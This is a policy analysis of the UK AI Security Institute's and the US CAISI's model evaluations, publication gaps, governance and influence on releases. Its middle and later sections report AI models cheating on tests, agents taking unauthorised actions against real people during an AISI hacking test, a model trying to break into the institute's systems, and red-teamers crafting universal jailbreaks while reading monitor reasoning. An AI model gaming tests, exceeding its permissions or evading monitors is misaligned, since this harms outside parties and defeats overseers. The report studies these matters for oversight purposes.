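By calendar year, the UK institute published two, one and then six such evaluations, and the US centre published two, two and then three. So neither body publishes fewer than it did under its old name. But the numbers are small and depend on the counting rule. A looser rule would add two posts from the UK institute in the first half of 2026, one on how seven models performed in simulated attacks and one on tests for sabotage.

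Three of the reports were joint, which leaves 13 different ones.

| Published | By | Models | Country | Time since release | Risks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Nov 2024 | Both | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | US | 4 weeks | Biology, hacking, software development, safeguards |
| 18 Dec 2024 | Both | OpenAI o1 | US | 2 weeks | Biology, hacking, software development |
| 30 Sep 2025 | US | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | China | 6 weeks (V3.1) | Hacking, safeguards, hijacking of agents, censorship |
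| 26 Nov 2025 | UK | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | US | Days (Opus 4.5) | Alignment |
| 12 Dec 2025 | US | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 5 weeks | Hacking, censorship |
| 13 Apr 2026 | UK | Claude Mythos Preview | US | Under 2 weeks | Hacking |
| About 1 May 2026 | UK | GPT-5.5 | US | About 1 week | Hacking |
| 1 May 2026 | US | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | About 1 week | Hacking |
| Mid-July 2026 | UK | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 3–5 weeks (GLM-5.2) | Hacking |
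| 17 Jul 2026 | US | GLM-5.2 | China | 4 weeks | Hacking, safeguards, hijacking of agents |
| 21 Jul 2026 | UK | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos Preview | US | Up to about 5 months | Cheating in tests |
| 23 Jul 2026 | Both | Kimi K3 | China | 1 week | Hacking |
| 28 Sep 2026 | UK | GPT-6 Astra | US | Under 4 weeks | Unauthorised attacks by agents |

The US centre published two reports before its renaming, both on American models, and has published five since, all on Chinese models. The UK institute has published seven since its renaming, five on American models and two on Chinese ones.

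The American change was government policy. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump directed the centre to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A reader might reasonably suspect that a centre with such instructions would find whatever the Secretary wanted.

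The later reports give some reason to trust the staff. In September 2025 the centre found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the following April, the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven tests, and the centre listed that among its key findings. It had also chosen the tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked only those on which the Chinese model did badly.

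Biology is another gap in the record. Both reports from 2024 covered it, but the only later one to do so is on GLM-5.2. For that model, the centre measured whether it answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. By contrast, ten of the 13 reports cover hacking. The shortage of published biology results doesn't prove that either body has stopped testing for biological risks, because a detailed report on what a model knows about pathogens could itself be dangerous.

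### Could an outsider check the results?

When a report gives only a conclusion, readers have to trust the institute. If it includes scores, they can compare models, and if it also gives error margins, the number of attempts and the spending limit, they can judge whether a difference is real. The best reports include enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

The reports on Chinese models come close to that. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is 21 pages long, describes each set of test tasks and gives an error margin for nearly every score. The staff first repeated two of the developer's tests to check that they had set the model up correctly. They also noted that their scores on a well-known programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', and suggested reasons.

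The centre combines its tests into a single measure of ability using a method from school examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and estimates both from the results. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The centre then rescales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. A reader who disagrees with the centre's choices, such as giving equal weight to mathematics and hacking, can see where those choices enter the calculation.

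Some of the tests are private, including the centre's own programming test, PortBench. Nobody outside the centre can rerun it, but there is a good reason to keep it secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on it.

The public most needs reports on models it can't test itself. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and check a report's findings, but only the developer and a few trusted testers can use a leading American model with its safeguards off. An independent report on such a model gives the public information it can't get any other way, and the US centre hasn't published one since 2024.

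The UK institute has published evaluations since its renaming. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute ran each of five models 475 times on hacking tasks. The share of runs in which a model tried a forbidden shortcut ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. With 475 runs, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, or more if runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is therefore probably real, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which had a rate of 11.4%, could easily be chance.

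AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* discloses limitations in its method. The institute used another AI model to search the records for cheating, which probably missed some cases, so it calls its rates minimums. It also could not see the full written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Comparing the two institutes' findings is another check. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best models with published weights trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The US centre independently found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as the same Claude model. Its estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind doesn't contradict this, because it concerns a different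 model and averages hacking with four other subjects.

The two bodies are not fully independent, because they share software. In April 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, its program for running evaluations, free of charge. Inspect gives a model its tasks and tools, records what the model does and scores the result. The US centre used it to test both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. A flaw in Inspect could therefore produce the same error in both bodies' results.

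Still, the centre has capable engineers and could have used something else, so its choice is good evidence of British skill. It is weaker evidence of present capacity, since people can keep using a program long after its developers have left. Maintenance is better evidence of present capacity. In August 2025 the UK institute added tools for isolating agents under test, and in early 2026 it added a program for analysing their records. It released further free tools in the following months, including one that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

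### The reported ban of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified testing of models' hacking ability. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the US centre to stop publishing reports on its model tests while the government carried out the order.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the *Journal*'s story. The newspaper's unnamed sources described growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The sources expected the centre to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre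 was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and told the *Journal* that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Budd, 2026). He asked them to let the centre continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish it. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about flaws in Chinese models. He also praised the National Security Agency's expertise and wanted it to work with the centre. His press release four days later, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), was blunter than the letter, which never used the word "resume".

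Budd cited the *Journal* as his source, so his letter doesn't independently confirm the ban. The letter and the story rest on the same anonymous officials. The letter does show that a senator from the president's own party took the story seriously enough to object.

Publication soon resumed, if it had ever stopped. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, 38 days after the *Journal*'s story and three weeks after Budd's letter. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, before the Chinese developer's deadline for publishing the model's weights, so defenders could learn what the model could do before criminals could download it and remove its safeguards.

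The White House may have lifted the ban, perhaps because of Budd, or the *Journal*'s sources may have exaggerated a short delay. It seems most likely, though, that the ban applied only to American models. Both July reports are about Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan directs the centre to cover, and a rule against revealing the weaknesses of American models would fit the stated worry about misuse.

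The ban may have changed less than the headlines suggested. By June 2026 the centre had gone almost 18 months without publishing a report on an American model, so the officials may have made an existing practice into a formal rule. That would still matter, because a new director could change a practice more easily than a rule.

### Secret work or no work

The centre doesn't appear to have published a named-model evaluation since 23 July, a gap of 135 days as of 5 December. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But the centre has always published irregularly, with earlier gaps between reports of 286 days (December 2024 to September 2025) and 140 days (December 2025 to May 2026).

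A rough calculation shows how little the gap proves. The centre published five reports in the 415 days from its first renaming to 23 July 2026. At that rate we would expect

5 × 135 ÷ 415 ≈ 1.6

reports in the next 135 days. If reports came at random, the chance of none would be e^−1.6, or about 20%. They don't come quite at random, since the centre tends to write one when a Chinese company releases a strong model. Nobody should read much into a gap that would occur by chance one time in five.

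Both institutes have also always kept most of their results private. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) cites NIST's count of more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026. By then CAISI had published five reports covering seven models. It had therefore published at most about one in six of its evaluations, if an evaluation normally means a test of one model, which NIST doesn't specify.

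The British share was similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of over 30 models released between 2022 and October 2025. By that December, the institute had published evaluations naming only four of them. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* found two detailed evaluations, compared with 22 anonymised models.

The Trends Report pools its results, so readers learn how fast models are improving but mostly not which company has the weakest safeguards. It is good evidence that the institute is doing work but poor evidence that it is independent, because pooled results don't embarrass any particular company. The UK government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report would become a regular publication. If "regular" means yearly, the next one is due this month, and a long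 delay would be a warning sign.

The British record also contains clear cases of work that went unpublished at the time. The UK institute published no named-model evaluation in the first half of 2025, yet it tested Claude Opus 4 before that model's release in May. It also measured how far open models trailed closed ones that year, but did not publish the result, six to ten months, until July 2026. Meanwhile, it shared its findings with companies, national security bodies and foreign partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

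To tell whether a centre is testing in secret or has stopped, we therefore need evidence that testing leaves behind even when nobody publishes the results. Suppose a centre is equally likely to be still testing or to have stopped. If it is testing in secret, it has a 90% chance of publishing nothing for five months, and if it has stopped, the chance is 100%. Silence raises the probability that it has stopped only from 50% to 53%. Suppose also that a working centre has a 60% chance of being mentioned in a developer's system card in that time, while one that has stopped has a 5% chance, because of leftover work. If no mention appears as well, the probability that it has stopped rises to 73%. These figures are invented, but they show why a missing mention is much stronger evidence than a missing report.

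Some of the centre's testing appears only in reports on other models. The appendix to the GLM-5.2 assessment gives scores for Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which the centre had tested with some of the developers' safeguards switched off. It never published a separate report on any of the three. The scores are included only for comparison, but they show that the centre had special access to American models and the staff to use that access. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) contains similar comparisons.

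Spending records can also provide evidence of evaluations. The centre ran the Chinese models on rented servers with expensive chips, and the bills should show up in NIST's contracts. NIST's running count of evaluations is also useful. If officials still give the figure as "more than 40" in mid-2027, the centre has probably done little in the meantime.

The evidence since July is thinner. On 28 October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and that Scale ran about 30 advanced models on the questions. DualChem counts as a tool because the published results are Scale's. The partnership dates from February 2025, before the first renaming, so much of the work may be old. On 24 November, the centre released a draft guide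 to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

If ABC News's description was right in early November, the guide shows that it no longer held at the end of the month, at least for guidance. Technical people still work at the centre, but neither publication shows that they have tested a new model since July. Classified tests elsewhere in the government wouldn't settle the question, because the centre's own task is to lead *unclassified* evaluations. The public record is good evidence of testing up to July 2026, but it doesn't show whether testing continued after that.

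### An accident in the UK institute's own tests

The UK institute's response to a security incident is also evidence of capacity. AI agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system and traced it to the agents. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They also stopped all related tests and cut off internal access to the most capable models. The institute found no resulting harm outside the tests, and the agents had not tried to break out of the isolated system they ran in.

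That response was quick, but it followed a late discovery. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring detected it because nobody was watching the test as it ran. The staff had deliberately given the agents internet access. They had also set up some of the tasks incorrectly, which gave the agents reason to think no permitted solution existed.

The institute also had an earlier warning. Its article on cheating, published a week before the discovery, described a model that faced an accidentally impossible task and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. The same two conditions, a faulty task and an open internet connection, were present again in late July. The institute wrote that it had secured its systems further after the earlier case, but it had evidently left internet access open. It later admitted that it had been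 too slow to reconsider whether open access was still an acceptable risk.

Other testers had made similar mistakes. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in the previous month that their models had hacked into real organisations during routine tests. The institute was therefore about as careful as the leading companies. That is a fair defence, though a body whose purpose is to anticipate such risks might be expected to do better.

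Its candour is more impressive. It published its account a week after the discovery, along with a technical report, contacted those affected and said that it planned an independent review by METR. It also gave enough numbers for readers to work out rates that it hadn't highlighted. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unauthorised actions, or 21%, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, or 3%. (Some of the runs affected one another, so these are not reliable estimates of how often each model would do it again.)

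The institute could hardly have kept the matter secret, because outsiders had already seen some of the agents' activity and the website where much of it took place had its own records. But it chose to explain what it had done wrong when it could have published a few vague sentences.

The UK institute's riskiest tests stayed on hold for about nine weeks. During that time it had less capacity to test hacking, whatever its staff and budget, and it published only one blog post between the incident report and 28 September. Other work continued, and OpenAI published the institute's results on GPT-6 Astra in early September. The institute had resumed most of its work by around 1 October, when it described the security changes it had made and those still to come. These changes were part of a plan to monitor tests live and limit internet access more tightly.

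The pause had a stated cause, a list of repairs and an end, which makes it different from a decline. The institute also based a test on the accident, and reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in a simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. METR's review, once complete, would be stronger evidence of whether the repairs work, because so far the institute has mostly assessed them itself.

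The US centre hasn't published an account of a comparable accident, so an outsider can't tell whether it has had one. The nearest equivalent is Hamin and Edelman's article, which disclosed that models had reached a solution by cheating in at least 4.8% of the records from one of the centre's hacking tests.

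## Who directs the testing and receives the results

Whoever controls an institute's reports can mislead the public even if its staff, budget and access to models are unchanged. Suppose an institute tests 20 models and finds a serious flaw in six, or 30%. If its superiors let it report on all 14 sound models but only two of the flawed ones, the public sees flaws in two of 16 models, or 12.5%, even though every report is accurate. Superiors who choose which models to test can hide even more, because the institute won't find flaws in models it never tests.

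Some outside control is proper, since elected politicians are supposed to set priorities for government bodies. For example, a minister might ask for more work on biological weapons risks. But a minister who tells staff to skip a particular model or leave out a result is overruling them on the questions they were hired to answer.

### Five checks on control

| Check | Where to look | How it can mislead |
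|---|---|---|
| Formal reporting line | Laws, organisation charts, budget documents | Staff may take instructions from someone who isn't on the chart |
| Actual reporting line | Who speaks for the institute, who sees its drafts, what staff tell legislators and reporters | Most of the evidence is anonymous, and regular contact with a powerful office doesn't prove that it gives orders |
| Choice of subjects | Subjects that appear or disappear after a political announcement | Staff may drop a subject because the tests have stopped being useful |
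| Power to publish | Reports that embarrass the government or a company it favours | Some results are too dangerous to publish |
| Protection from dismissal | Terms of appointment, and how earlier directors left | A director with a secure job can still lose the budget |

The best evidence of an institute's independence comes from occasions when it had something unwelcome to report. If an institute has never disagreed with its government, it may be independent and happen to agree, or its staff may have learned to leave out unwelcome findings.

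Neither AI institute has protections comparable to those of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances. A 2011 law gives the office complete discretion over how it does its work, and the chancellor needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss its chair.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the lead on testing models' hacking ability to agencies outside the Commerce Department. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts three agencies in charge: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency; and CISA, which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure from hackers. They had 60 days to complete two tasks.

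One task was to develop classified tests of how well models can hack, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The other was to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive it early. The government's access period comes before the release to those partners, so it may end well before the public release.

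| Body | Role in the tests and framework |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Joint lead |
| NSA | Joint lead; its director decides the threshold |
| CISA | Joint lead; its director advises on the threshold |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the tests, the framework and the threshold |
| Commerce Department, through the director of NIST | Advises on the tests and framework; not among the named advisers on the threshold |
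| US centre | Not mentioned |

The NSA director's power over the threshold is the most important, because the threshold determines which models the framework covers. Budd, the Republican senator who defended the centre in June, read the order as also letting the director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The wording is ambiguous, and that decision may belong to all three lead agencies, but NIST doesn't make it on either reading.

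The centre can take part in the process only through its parent agency, NIST. Washington Technology noted that the draft Politico obtained in May lacked the words "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology", so even this route was a late addition. In July NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting head, so the official whom the lead agencies must consult now runs both. This makes it easier for the centre's staff to contribute, but it doesn't give them a right to test a model, see the classified results or object to the threshold.

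The centre could also do more than the order's text suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order doesn't specify which organisations should do technical work such as building the tests. The NSA could ask the centre's staff to build some of them, but it also has its own unit, the AI Security Center. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told the NSA to work through that unit with industry on the security of advanced AI. This work could include joint testing. The order provided no new money, so any of these agencies would have to pay for the work from existing budgets.

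### The framework that nobody published

The 60 days ended on Saturday, 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said on Monday, 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had earlier commented on a draft. The Office of the National Cyber Director was due to host a meeting on 4 August to take companies through the framework, Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in The Information. Semafor wrote that the companies had not seen details before that meeting, though it may have meant details of the final version.

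The government has kept the framework private, although The Next Web notes that only the tests and the threshold are classified. Participating companies receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, five weeks after the meeting. A month later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The companies being tested could therefore influence rules that the public and smaller developers had never seen. Consulting these companies makes sense in a voluntary scheme, but outsiders can't tell what changed at their request.

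The framework's contents are known only through people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios that it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which would make the framework broader than the order's tests of hacking. The framework excludes open models, so it can't replace the centre's work on Chinese models with published weights, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

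The same people said that various officials would carry out the reviews, with no single office in charge. The centre is probably involved, since Reuters wrote in October that it plays a role in the framework, but the extent of that role is not public. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA was taking a key part in the testing, though the agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were participating.

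### Who the US centre's staff answer to

On paper, the centre's staff answer to the director of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. In practice, this seems to have changed during 2026. In October The Information reported that, about six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage the centre from the White House. Reuters, which relayed the story, wrote that the three senior officials due to move from the centre to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

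The invitation would date from around April, when Collin Burns lost the director's job. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. The story, carried by ABC News, relied on two former government officials who knew of the continuing conversations and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, but sent a statement about the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

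The account of two anonymous former officials would be weak evidence alone, because they may have heard about the request second-hand and may dislike the policy. The earlier story makes their account more credible. Its sources were serving officials, one at the White House and one at Commerce, and neither had an obvious reason to invent an arrangement that critics were bound to attack. The stories differ on whether people would move or only report to someone new, though these could be two stages of one change. The White House therefore probably now has a say in running the centre, but neither story shows that anyone there has altered a finding.

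According to ABC News, some people argue that a closer connection would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It could also make warnings more useful by getting them quickly to someone who can act on them. Critics worry that officials could soften findings to please the industry, and the administration does have a policy to defend. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the administration announced a voluntary accord with AI companies on 29 September, the vice president praised working with companies over regulating them.

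The informality is itself a problem, because an informal request may leave no record of who stopped a test or delayed a report. A formal transfer would produce documents that Congress could ask for. The centre's staff could also plausibly get instructions from Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross or Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump named as his AI czar in October.

### Subjects, publication and dismissal at the US centre

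The clearest change in what the centre tests concerns censorship. Trump's AI Action Plan told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". The centre covered censorship in both of its 2025 reports on Chinese models, but in none of the three from 2026. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick in a letter on 13 August whether the centre would test for censorship in future.

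It would be odd for the White House to suppress a subject that the president had ordered the centre to study. Staff may have decided that hacking was more urgent. The change began with the report of 1 May, a month before Executive Order 14409, so the order can't have caused it. The change came after Lutnick's reported invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross, but the timing proves little without evidence of who made the decision.

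The centre does worse on publication. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model tests. Khanna also asked why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He relies on press reports for these claims, so his letter is better evidence of concern in Congress than of what happened.

Protection from dismissal is the weakest point. No law established the centre, so its director has no statutory fixed term, and Burns lost the job within days. In his letter, Khanna says both that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned and that he was ousted. Either way, a successor who had to report bad news about an American model would have little job security.

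### How independent the UK institute is

The UK institute also lacks legal independence. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers answer for it in Parliament and can change what it studies, as Peter Kyle did when he dropped bias as a research topic in 2025.

The UK institute has had close ties to the prime minister from the start. The taskforce it grew out of in 2023 reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Later, those ties depended more on individuals. Jade Leung worked for both the institute and the prime minister until September 2026. Henry de Zoete, who was director by then, had been Rishi Sunak's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, answered questions about the institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1.

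These links help the institute's warnings reach the top of government, but they resemble the American arrangement that worries critics. The main difference is that no comparable report has emerged of the prime minister's staff telling the institute what to publish. Because the links are between individuals, the institute can also lose one whenever somebody changes jobs.

The UK institute also works with an intelligence agency, GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. When the government renamed the institute, it said the institute would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises the country on defending its computers. The institute's interim director in mid-2026 had come from GCHQ. Yet the institute runs its own tests, and in 2026 it published several evaluations of named American models' hacking ability. An institute can therefore work with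 an intelligence agency and still inform the public.

The UK institute's independence from ministers has not been severely tested in public. The report on its August security incident was candid, but it embarrassed the institute and two American companies more than the government. A harder test would come if the institute found a serious flaw in a model that ministers wanted to use in public services. The government has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about such uses, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models the institute tests. Staff have some protection because ministers can't normally dismiss individual civil servants, but specialists on temporary contracts can lose their jobs when those contracts end.

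The institute also needs goodwill from developers, because they can refuse to supply their next model. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release in September, although an OpenAI model had come out worst in the institute's July report on cheating. This is decent evidence that the institute can publish mildly embarrassing results without losing access. It doesn't rule out self-censorship, because outsiders can't see what staff leave out to avoid annoying a company. The White House's request that developers withhold new models from the institute was a different problem, because the companies' goodwill couldn't prevent it.

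### Did American capacity move or disappear?

One view is that the US government has lost nothing, because testing has moved to agencies with more power and better secret information. The NSA employs people who break into foreign networks, so it can judge whether a model's hacking would work against a real target, and it can use classified knowledge of how other countries attack. Developers also can't train their models on tests they have never seen. Capacity, as defined earlier, doesn't require publication or a particular agency. Semafor reported that the framework would probably resemble evaluations already under way, which suggests some continuity.

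The opposing view is that the government has lost breadth, openness and independent judgement. The loss of breadth is the most serious concern. The order's tests cover only hacking, while the centre's work also covers biological and chemical weapons. A government could become excellent at spotting models that are dangerous hackers and still miss one that helps someone make a pathogen. If the centre still tests American models for those risks, the two programmes complement each other. If it has stopped, there is no public evidence that the NSA has taken over those tests.

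Most of the loss of openness predates the order. The centre had published no evaluation of an American model since December 2024. The order added secrecy about the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes giving part of the work to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, while government agencies keep the final decision. Because those research centres depend on the agencies whose work they would be checking, rather than on AI companies, for money, they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

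Independent judgement is harder to assess because the NSA has conflicting interests. It helps defend American networks, which gives it a reason to warn about dangerous models. It is also a likely customer, since the memorandum of 5 June called for making the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. If the NSA wants to use a model for its own hacking, it may be less impartial in judging whether that model's hacking ability is too dangerous.

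Political favouritism is another worry. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that secret rules would let a president give early access to friends and deny it to opponents. In its hypothetical example, the Republican National Committee receives a model before an election and the Democratic National Committee does not. The think tank is a strong critic of the administration and cites no actual case, but the secrecy would make one hard to discover.

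A list of tests would do the most to settle the argument. For each major American model since June 2026, it would show which subjects the government tested, which agency was in charge and whether the centre's staff took part. Even without the results, it would show whether anyone was testing for biological risks. Auditors with security clearances could count the people doing the work and compare the NSA's assessments with the UK institute's results on the same models. They could also look for a case in which testers gave an unwelcome warning, and trace who received it and whether anyone changed it.

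Until such evidence appears, the case for a transfer is reasonable for hacking and weak for everything else. Even for hacking, the government may have added a second group of testers, in charge of the American models, rather than transferred the existing one. Only three officials are reported to have moved out of the centre, all to the White House, and the centre was still testing Chinese models for hacking in July.

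## Influence on release decisions

Even a sound test that reaches the right official may change nothing, because neither the UK institute nor the US centre can order a developer to act. Influence on a release can be divided into five levels, from the developer reading a finding and ignoring it to cancelling the launch, and each level needs different evidence.

| Level | What the developer does | Evidence needed | How it can mislead |
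|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding delivered | Receives the result before launch | Dated confirmation from either side | The result may have arrived too late to use |
| 2. Flaw fixed | Removes one weakness | A description of the flaw and the fix, ideally with a retest | A slightly different attack may still work |
| 3. Safeguards strengthened | Improves its defence against a whole class of attacks | A description of the redesign, and new tests that are harder to beat | Other improvements may have come at the same time |
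| 4. Release limited or delayed | Launches later, to fewer customers or with fewer features | A statement naming the test as a reason, or the original launch plan | Companies delay launches for many reasons and rarely publish their plans |
| 5. Release stopped | Drops the launch | Internal documents or testimony | Outsiders may never learn that the model existed |

The levels rank findings roughly by how much they burden the developer, which isn't the same as how much harm they prevent. Fixing one flaw in a product with hundreds of millions of users may prevent more harm than delaying a minor model by a week.

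Cases at the lower levels are also more likely to become public. Companies are usually willing to announce that they fixed a flaw, but a cancelled model has no system card to record the decision. The lack of a known case at level 5 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

### When the developer might have acted anyway

Suppose an institute reports 12 flaws and the developer fixes them all before launch. If the developer's staff already knew about five and would have found another four in time, the institute contributed only three of the fixes, though outsiders see 12. Companies that pay the public for reports of software bugs routinely mark duplicates, so a developer could easily publish how many of the flaws it already knew about. It can only guess how many of the others it would have found without the institute.

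OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows why influence is hard to judge. The UK institute tested the model beforehand, and OpenAI at first let only a group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI would probably have restricted Astra without the institute's tests, even though this looks like influence at level 4. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the stronger protections to the company's own risk framework, under which Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking, and doesn't name any government tester. When OpenAI announced the limits before the launch, it also discussed an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

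The order of events can also be misleading about an institute's influence. Four weeks before Mythos 5.1 launched, the UK institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had acted against real people during the institute's tests. Ticong reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of Anthropic's simulations, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. This improvement may not be due to the institute, because Anthropic had found similar behaviour in its own tests and may have finished much of the new model's training before the institute's accident.

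### Tracing a finding to a change

To trace influence, an outsider can work through these steps for a single release:

1. Find out what the testers reported, from the institute's report or the system card.
2. Look for a change that matches it. "We improved our safeguards" matches almost any finding, while a fix for one named trick matches very few.
3. Put the test, the change and the release in order of date. A change made after the release may protect users, but it didn't affect the decision to release.
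4. Look for other causes, such as the developer's own tests, other outside testers, a security incident or a government order.
5. Record who vouches for each step.

System cards are usually the best source for the first step but a poor one for the second, because they describe the safeguards at launch and often leave out earlier versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, has three sections on the UK institute's tests, which covered alignment, monitorability and safeguards, but none on the US centre. In the introduction, OpenAI writes that it reproduces each reported jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards), reduces the problem and tests again. This policy is sensible, but it doesn't prove that any particular problem was fixed. The section on the institute's safeguard tests takes up less than one of the card's roughly 80 pages.

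The best accounts of what testers found and what developers changed are two blog posts, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, published on 12 September 2025. Both describe work that continued after the British institute was renamed in February 2025, and OpenAI's also describes a test the US centre ran in July, a month after it was renamed.

### The British case: ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

In May 2025 the UK institute began trying to break the safeguards that OpenAI was building to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. OpenAI planned to use those safeguards in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and in the GPT-5 model. It released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

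OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the institute's staff looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards across many harmful requests. They had access to unreleased prototypes, models with some of the protections removed, and OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger, so they could see why an attack had failed and adjust it. OpenAI switched off individual safeguards so that they could test the others separately.

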